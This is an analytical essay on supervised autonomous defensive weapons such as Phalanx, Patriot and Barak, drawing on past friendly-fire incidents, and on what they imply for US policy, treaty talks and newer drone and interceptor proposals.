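The head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, accepted the criticism but argued that the missile would have hit even if everything had been working. Two other Israeli ships had detected it, and their crews had taken it for Israeli jets coming home. His argument is strong if a person had to approve the shot, but weaker for automatic fire, since Barak could have fired without anyone recognising the missile. The crews' mistake even suggests that a veto would have been dangerous that night, because a crew who thought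 they saw a friendly jet would have tried to stop the launch. But if missiles and returning jets looked so alike, an automatic weapon might have fired at the jets on another night.

In *Attack on INS Hanit*, a technical analysis written for a series of naval wargames, Carlson worked out from photographs of the damage that the missile came from directly astern, where the ship's superstructure would have blocked its Phalanx gun in any mode. Barak would have had a "fleeting chance" of stopping it, but only in automatic mode, which the crew had not selected. Industry sources told Kessner that any of the ship's four layers of defence could have stopped the missile, but Carlson's geometry is better evidence, at least for the Phalanx.

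No supervisor on *Stark* or *Hanit* vetoed a shot, so the two cases are good evidence against leaving automatic defences off, but only indirect evidence against giving someone a veto once the defences are on. The sample is also biased, because nobody holds an inquiry when a ship keeps its gun in stand-by for months and so never fires at a friendly helicopter.

Both navies punished officers for being unready. Brindel and the tactical action officer received reprimands and left the US Navy. The Israeli navy removed the officer who had deactivated Barak and barred him from serving on its ships, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*. Such punishments probably make the next crew quicker to use their weapons, which can do harm. A year after the attack on *Stark*, USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in the same region. In the Department of Defense file on that case,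 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs listed "the STARK tragedy" among the background events.

### Hawley's rule of prudent use

Hawley criticises the Army's use of Patriot's automatic mode but still thinks crews need it against saturation attacks, which could overwhelm operators who approve each shot or supervise too closely. In such an attack, q is low because most tracks are hostile, and f is high because nobody has time to examine them. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force required its permission for every Patriot shot, a rule that would have done great harm in such a raid.

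Everywhere else Hawley wants what he calls prudent use, which has three requirements:

- Users accept that the system can be wrong. They build up trust through experience, and only for the situations in which they have seen it work.
- Crews have real expertise, which they gain from practice on hard cases.
- Developers try out prototypes with expert operators while they can still change the design. In American practice, most of the serious testing comes when the system is nearly finished.

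One difficulty is that the crew have to know when a saturation attack is under way. In Riggs's account, a Patriot crew saw fifteen false missiles at once. If they had learned to switch to automatic in a mass attack, the system would probably have fired at all fifteen. The crew had learned Hawley's first requirement only after a pilot's death.

A second difficulty is that prudent use requires crews to supervise a complex automated system reliably, which Hawley himself calls "an unreasonable performance expectation". He says he is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. He places current systems on a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation is too unreliable to leave alone and people monitor it too poorly to intervene well. Hawley says that organisations have learned to stay wary for years on nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, but that Patriot units had not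 done so in 2003 and still hadn't in 2017.

The rule is probably right about the two extremes, a heavy missile raid and a sky full of friendly jets. There is little evidence for where to draw the line between them. Jones and colleagues ran simulations that automated more of the decision as the pressure rose, but they left simultaneous engagements and better data on human decision times to future work. Both are needed to understand a saturation attack.

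### Cummings's case for certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, who studied how many missiles one operator can manage, would rely much less on the person at the console. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that "meaningful human control" often means asking tired people to make fatal decisions with bad information and no time. In 1994, for example, American F-15 pilots misidentified two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

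Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" instead, at two levels. Before an attack, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Before anyone uses the weapon at all, its makers and the armed force that buys it must prove that it identifies targets and responds to unexpected events significantly better than people in similar circumstances. Cummings would also end American weapon makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Cummings thinks it would be more ethical to use a certified weapon if it makes fewer mistakes than people.

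The proposal concerns offensive weapons that use artificial intelligence. Cummings describes Patriot and Iron Dome as mainly automated, so applying the proposal to them extends it beyond its original scope, but it suits such systems in some ways. Phalanx, for example, follows fixed rules, which engineers can test far more easily than a learned classifier. Certification would also put more responsibility on a weapon's developers.

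The test Cummings proposes doesn't quite fit the decision whether to keep a veto, because it compares the weapon with a person. The choice is between the weapon alone and the weapon with a person watching. Suppose people working alone would mislabel 20% of the tracks they call hostile, and a weapon only 10%. The weapon would pass the test. But because people make different mistakes from the weapon, they can still catch some of its errors, and with the values of h, f, A and B used above, a veto would prevent 5 units of harm per track and cause 3.6.

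Cummings concedes that nobody yet knows how to certify a system that reasons from uncertain data, because engineers can't predict when it will misidentify something. Hawley's experience suggests that if the decisive tests come at the end of development, the people running the programme will have little time or money to redesign a weapon that fails, and a strong incentive to pass it. ARI's idea of certifying before the contract award would help if a working prototype exists by then.

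A certificate also covers only the conditions of the test. Patriot's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have passed a test on a range with no friendly aircraft and still been just as dangerous in Kuwait. Cummings's first level of certification could restrict the weapon to areas without friendly aircraft. Someone would still have to notice if friendly jets entered those areas, and have the authority to switch the weapon out of automatic mode.

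## What do these weapons show about newer proposals for autonomy?

American policy is more lenient towards supervised autonomous weapons than towards other autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop it, and again before they field it. Since 2012 the Department of Defense has exempted from this requirement supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks. Supporters of newer kinds of autonomy can cite these weapons as a precedent, but how good a precedent they are depends on what the old and new weapons have in common.

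### The exemption in American policy

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive exempted a supervised weapon only if it was for "local defense" against attacks that were time-critical or came in large numbers. The weapon had to protect a fixed base with people in it or the crewed ship or vehicle that carried it, and it could not select people as targets. Phalanx on a destroyer meets all these conditions.

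An exempt weapon may not select people as targets, but it may select a jet with a crew aboard, because the jet is a machine. The exemption removes only the senior review. An exempt weapon must still pass tests and a legal review, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive gives no reasons for the exemption, so the exemption is better evidence that officials were used to these weapons than that they had found them safe.

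In 2023 the Department of Defense widened the exemption:

| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | anything except people | "materiel targets" |
| Defence of bases | fixed bases with people in them | also by weapons that stand elsewhere and work over a network |
| Defence of crewed ships and vehicles | by weapons aboard | also by weapons elsewhere, over a network |
| Defence of uncrewed ships and vehicles | not exempt | exempt once they are deployed on operations |

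The 2023 edition changes the rules most for uncrewed vehicles, because it doesn't require their defence to be local or the attack to be sudden or large. A supervised gun that protects a robot boat from one slow helicopter could be exempt. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz wrote that controllers were close enough to disable supervised weapons by hand. A supervisor in another country couldn't do that with a robot boat's gun.

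The 2023 edition is stricter in other ways. Officials must record their decision that a weapon is exempt. A weapon that has passed the senior review needs another one if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some added design constraints, but objected that the Pentagon could still waive the review and had left key terms ambiguous.

It is hard to tell how much the exemption matters in practice, because the review may rarely have taken place. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had waived it, which the deputy secretary of defense may do when there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA,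 a database of AI laws.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers artificial intelligence in national security and doesn't mention supervised weapons or their exemption. Trump wanted faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also rigorous testing and systems that people can control.

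The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Phalanx in automatic mode meets that definition, but a weapon whose supervisor could act only after it had done great damage might also meet it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that a supervisor be able to stop a weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the Pentagon replaced that wording with the memorandum's, it would weaken the standard for supervision.

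The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon seems not to have published a revised directive by early December, although it may have issued one without releasing it. On 23 September *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article on weapons reviews, still described the senior review as current policy. So the public doesn't know whether supervised weapons will keep their exemption, lose it or get a wider one.

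The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for uncrewed weapons should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the 90-day deadline a week after Trump set it. He wrote that looser rules could lead to friendly-fire shootdowns and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Gallego (2026) added that such an accident could cost the United States its bases or overflight rights in the country where it happened. That would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. No public inquiry into the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 or 2024 found such a trick, so those cases offer little guidance on whether a supervisor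 would notice it.

A Senate committee wants to write the senior review into law. Its draft defence bill would also require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons and end their engagements (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon would have to keep records of how weapons select targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon.

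Reports of near misses would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence on existing weapons. But the Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of its office that would test the weapons.

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic has made critics more suspicious of the revision. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected that refusal in February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. But the dispute was about weapons without a supervisor, so it is weak evidence of the Pentagon's plans for supervised weapons.

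### Existing defences in the treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts, which works by consensus, has been drafting text for a possible new instrument. The version they discussed in 2025 defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies or selects a target and engages it without human intervention in those tasks, and Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition.

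The draft calls for human judgement and control suited to the circumstances, but it doesn't ban everything it describes. The experts' 2023 report had already listed ways to achieve this control, such as limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates. A navy that switches Phalanx to automatic for a few minutes on an empty sea could reasonably argue that it already complies.

Several governments have taken positions that would spare existing defences. In 2018 China proposed to count a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started, which would exclude every supervised weapon. Russia has argued that highly automated weapons already in service don't belong in a special category that needs restrictions. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States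 told a UN meeting in 2016 that the right level of human judgement depends on the circumstances.

Many other states want firmer rules. In 2023, Human Rights Watch counted dozens that were interested in a treaty against weapons without meaningful human control, and the UN had set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, states agreed to continue work on an instrument until 2028 but did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. The general law of war and national rules such as the American directive still govern existing defences.

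Governments and campaigners tolerate these defences for different reasons, so that tolerance is a poor guide to whether they would accept newer weapons. A drone that attacks vehicles but can be recalled would pass China's test because somebody can stop it, but would fail Docherty's test for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots because it doesn't target munitions in controlled surroundings.

### The argument by precedent

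The argument from old weapons to new ones has four steps:

1. Armed forces have used supervised autonomous weapons for decades.
2. The record of these weapons is acceptable.
3. Newer autonomous weapons resemble them.
4. So newer weapons are acceptable under the same supervision.

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, cites eight decades of American experience as evidence that autonomous functions are safe.

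These weapons have been in use for decades, but that is less impressive than it sounds because the public record contains so few combat firings that were clearly automatic.

Whether the record is acceptable depends on the weapon and the place. In 2003 the US Air Force did not accept Patriot's record and barred the batteries from firing without its permission. Guns used on the open sea have a better record, as long as crews kept friendly forces out of the way.

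Armed forces also had good reason to notice these weapons' mistakes, because most of the known victims of automatic fire were on their own side. A navy soon learns that one of its jets is missing, but a force whose drone destroys a farmer's truck behind enemy lines may never find out. Forty years without a reported error would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety for such a drone than for Phalanx.

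A new weapon may not be as safe as an old one, even if the two closely resemble each other. A naval gun can be safe because its supervisor is good or because the sea around it is empty. The published cases contain plenty of evidence that surroundings matter, but very few vetoes by supervisors. If the old gun was safe mainly because the sea was empty, a supervisor would not make a similar gun equally safe in a crowded place.

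### How the newer weapons compare

The table compares Phalanx with three kinds of newer weapon. Its entries for these describe typical designs and plans, and individual weapons differ.

| | Phalanx, automatic mode at sea | Gun against drones at a base | Interceptors in orbit for US missile defence | Drone that picks ground targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | missiles, aircraft, helicopters | mostly small drones | long-range missiles just after launch | radars, vehicles, possibly people |
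| **Place** | a few kilometres around one ship | around one base, perhaps near a town | above the enemy's territory | enemy territory, often with civilians |
| **Duration** | while the crew expect an attack | perhaps day and night | permanently on alert | one flight, from minutes to hours |
| **Rules** | written | written or learned | secret | often learned |
| **Communications** | supervisor aboard the same ship | cable or short radio link | long links through satellites | radio that the enemy tries to jam |
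| **Weapons per supervisor** | one or two | several | possibly hundreds | one today, many in some plans |

The anti-drone gun is closest to Phalanx, while the drone that picks ground targets differs from Phalanx in nearly every row of the table. Interceptors in orbit would fire at missiles, as Phalanx does, but in very different surroundings.

### Automated guns against drones

The military case for these guns is strong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones for each missile. At that ratio, cheap guns make more sense than Patriot missiles. Some of the new guns are also small, such as the American Bullfrog, a turret that uses cameras and image-recognition software to aim a machine gun at drones.

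Suppose a gun's sensors detect ten drones two kilometres away, flying towards it at 50 metres a second, and the gun should open fire at 500 metres. The drones take 30 seconds to cover the 1,500 metres in between, so a supervisor has three seconds for each, the same as in the earlier example of four fast missiles. On a base where no friendly drones fly, the supervisor could make a single decision for the whole group. If the base is under attack, the American exemption would very probably cover the gun.

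But friendly drones often do fly there. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and tracks them with Delta, battlefield software that also helps units tell friends from enemies. A gun connected to such a network could avoid shooting friendly drones. If the connection failed, they would appear as unknown tracks, as the returning jets did to USS *Gettysburg* in 2024. Shooting down a cheap friendly drone is a small loss. The greater danger is that a crew used to such losses will leave the gun in automatic mode when a helicopter comes in to land.

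Autonomy is harder to justify at a base inside the United States, where a drone overhead may belong to a spy or a hobbyist and carry no explosives. Waiting is therefore less dangerous than it would be in Ukraine, while falling bullets may endanger people nearby. The Pentagon nevertheless favours speed. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone requests as operational risks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) adds that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

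These orders deal with permission to buy and use the weapons, not with single shots. The Pentagon has a good reason for them, since slow approval of spectrum and safety requests can leave a base undefended. Still, officials who must report every refusal but not every risky approval will probably approve too much. After the attack on USS *Stark* in 1987, blame for being unready may have pushed crews in the same direction.

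### Interceptors for American missile defence

In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile defence for the whole United States, first called "Iron Dome for America" and later "Golden Dome". The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit long-range missiles while their engines are still burning.

Hitting a missile that early has real advantages. Its flame is easy to detect, it has not yet released decoys, and one hit destroys all its warheads. But the engines burn for only about three to five minutes. Suppose they burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 60 seconds to detect the missile and establish a track, and an interceptor has to fly 500 kilometres at an average of five kilometres a second. The time left for a decision is

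180 − 60 − 500/5 = 20 seconds

With engines that burn for 240 seconds, the time available would be 80 seconds. Nobody could reliably reach a president in 20 seconds, so people would have to delegate the decision to an officer on watch or to the computer. America's existing interceptors in Alaska and California allow much more time because they meet warheads midway through a flight of about half an hour. A person can approve those shots, so the case for automatic fire is weak.

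Iron Dome is a poor precedent for interceptors in orbit because its crews have watched it deal with thousands of real rockets. The crews of an American orbital system would have only tests and simulations to learn from, since no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another across an ocean. If they followed Hawley's advice to trust automation only in situations where people have seen it work, they would have almost no grounds for trusting the system.

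The Safeguard system of the 1970s is an imperfect precedent for orbital interceptors. It too was meant to stop nuclear missiles, but it would have fired into nearly empty space. Orbital interceptors would fire at rockets soon after launch, and countries launch rockets with satellites several times a week. Almost every large rocket that satellites have detected was peaceful or a test. In peacetime, a "hostile" label on a single rocket would therefore be wrong much more often than one on an object diving towards a warship.

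A missed missile could destroy a city, while an interceptor that hit another nuclear power's satellite launch could start a nuclear war. A large salvo would be much harder to mistake for a satellite launch than a single rocket would. A sensible rule might therefore allow automatic fire only after many launches at once and require human approval for a single one, but it would not protect against a first missile launched alone.

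The 1987 law, passed when the Reagan administration was planning interceptors in orbit, requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences fire, but it leaves open whether switching to automatic would meet that requirement. The directive's exemption for local defence is less likely to apply to orbital interceptors, because a whole country is hard to describe as a local target. An automatic mode for them would probably need the senior review.

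### Drones that pick ground targets

Most attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and the enemy can jam it. A drone that recognises its own target can continue without the link and needs fewer people. CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one small attack drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander who decides on the attack. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, so an army that needed fewer people for each strike would gain a great deal.

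How far armies have gone toward full autonomy is uncertain. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. A UN report in 2021 suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link, but the maker disputes that they were autonomous. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, but later writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These accounts may differ partly because they define full autonomy differently. Nobody has published how often these drones choose the wrong target.

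The usual objections concern civilians and are harder to answer on land than at sea. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of enemy military vehicles and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for them. The table shows what happens when the drone passes 20 enemy vehicles in each of two places.

| | Empty desert | Near a town |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles | 2 | 980 |
| Enemy vehicles labelled hostile | 19 | 19 |
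| Other vehicles labelled hostile | 0.02 | 9.8 |
| **Share of hostile labels that are wrong** | **0.1%** | **34%** |

The software is the same in both places. With the invented values in the earlier model, a veto was worth having once about 7% of hostile labels were wrong, so the drone would badly need a supervisor near the town, but it would have none if the enemy had jammed its radio. Jamming is a main reason to want such drones, and it also prevents anyone from supervising them. Phalanx never posed this problem because its crew are on the same ship.

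Ground targets can also change in ways that a missile can't. Soldiers may surrender, and a military truck may be carrying wounded people. A captain who decides beforehand to destroy every incoming missile would make the same decision about each one later, but a commander who decides to destroy every truck on a road might later choose to spare some of them.

The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, is a closer precedent for newer proposals than Phalanx. Its targets are easier to identify than trucks, because a military radar sends out a signal that few other things produce. Its long service supports autonomous attacks on targets about as distinctive as a radar, but it is not evidence about weapons that must tell one truck from another.

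Armed forces can also keep a person in the loop, approving each attack, even when a drone could attack without one. Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, advertises an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack each target, according to Just Security. Requiring approval gives up some of the advantage of autonomy when the radio fails. It also means an army could switch the drone from semi-automatic to automatic mode just by changing its orders.

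The American exemption for supervised weapons doesn't cover these drones, because they attack rather than defend a base or vehicle. They may still avoid the senior review, because the directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether the operator selected those targets. A tighter definition of "specific target group" would affect ground-attack weapons more than any change to the rules for supervised weapons.

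### Which lessons carry over

In 2003, Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles worked as designed, but they were so broad that they endangered every jet landing in Kuwait. All three kinds of newer weapon could pose the same risk, because each can move from a place where its rules work to one where they don't. The risk is greater with learned software. Engineers can read a written rule and notice that it is too broad, but they may find the same flaw in a learned model only by testing it on the right examples.

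Learned software also changes more often. As Wood and Hamilton explain, armies have good reason to retrain it on recent data from the battlefield, but even a small change in the data can alter its behaviour, and testing a version can take longer than producing the next one. Phalanx has kept the same basic criteria for decades, so experience with it accumulates. Suppose engineers retrain a drone's software after every 200 attacks, and the latest version has made no mistakes. Since

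(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

they can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1.5%. Then they retrain it, and have to show how much of that evidence still applies.

Wood and Hamilton want reviewers to start during development, with legal and military advisers working inside defence companies. That would address Hawley's complaint that serious testing comes when a design is nearly finished. But the companies could decide when to ask for advice, so the advisers would do more to help a willing company than to restrain a careless one. The armed forces would still need independent tests at the end of development.

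The 2003 shootdown of Lieutenant White's jet shows a risk of putting one person in charge of many weapons, because an order to make launchers ready also let them fire. An officer who releases fifty drones with one button could make the same mistake on a larger scale, unless preparing them and permitting them to attack are separate steps. The number of drones also limits how much supervision is possible. By the simplest formula from research on drone operators, a person who gives each drone ten seconds of attention at a time can supervise a hundred only if each can then operate alone for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes. That gap may be acceptable while the drones fly to an area, but not while they choose targets.

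CSIS argues that the directive should cover the software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones themselves. Aegis is evidence for this, because anyone who tested only its missiles, and not the ship's computer, would miss most of what can go wrong.

CSIS also wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now, arguing that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. Exercises are the right place to begin because crews can clear the area first. The crews in the Phalanx accidents of 1989 and 1996 did not. But an exercise range has few of the civilian trucks and retreating soldiers that make ground targeting difficult, so a drone could do well there for years and still be unsafe near a town.
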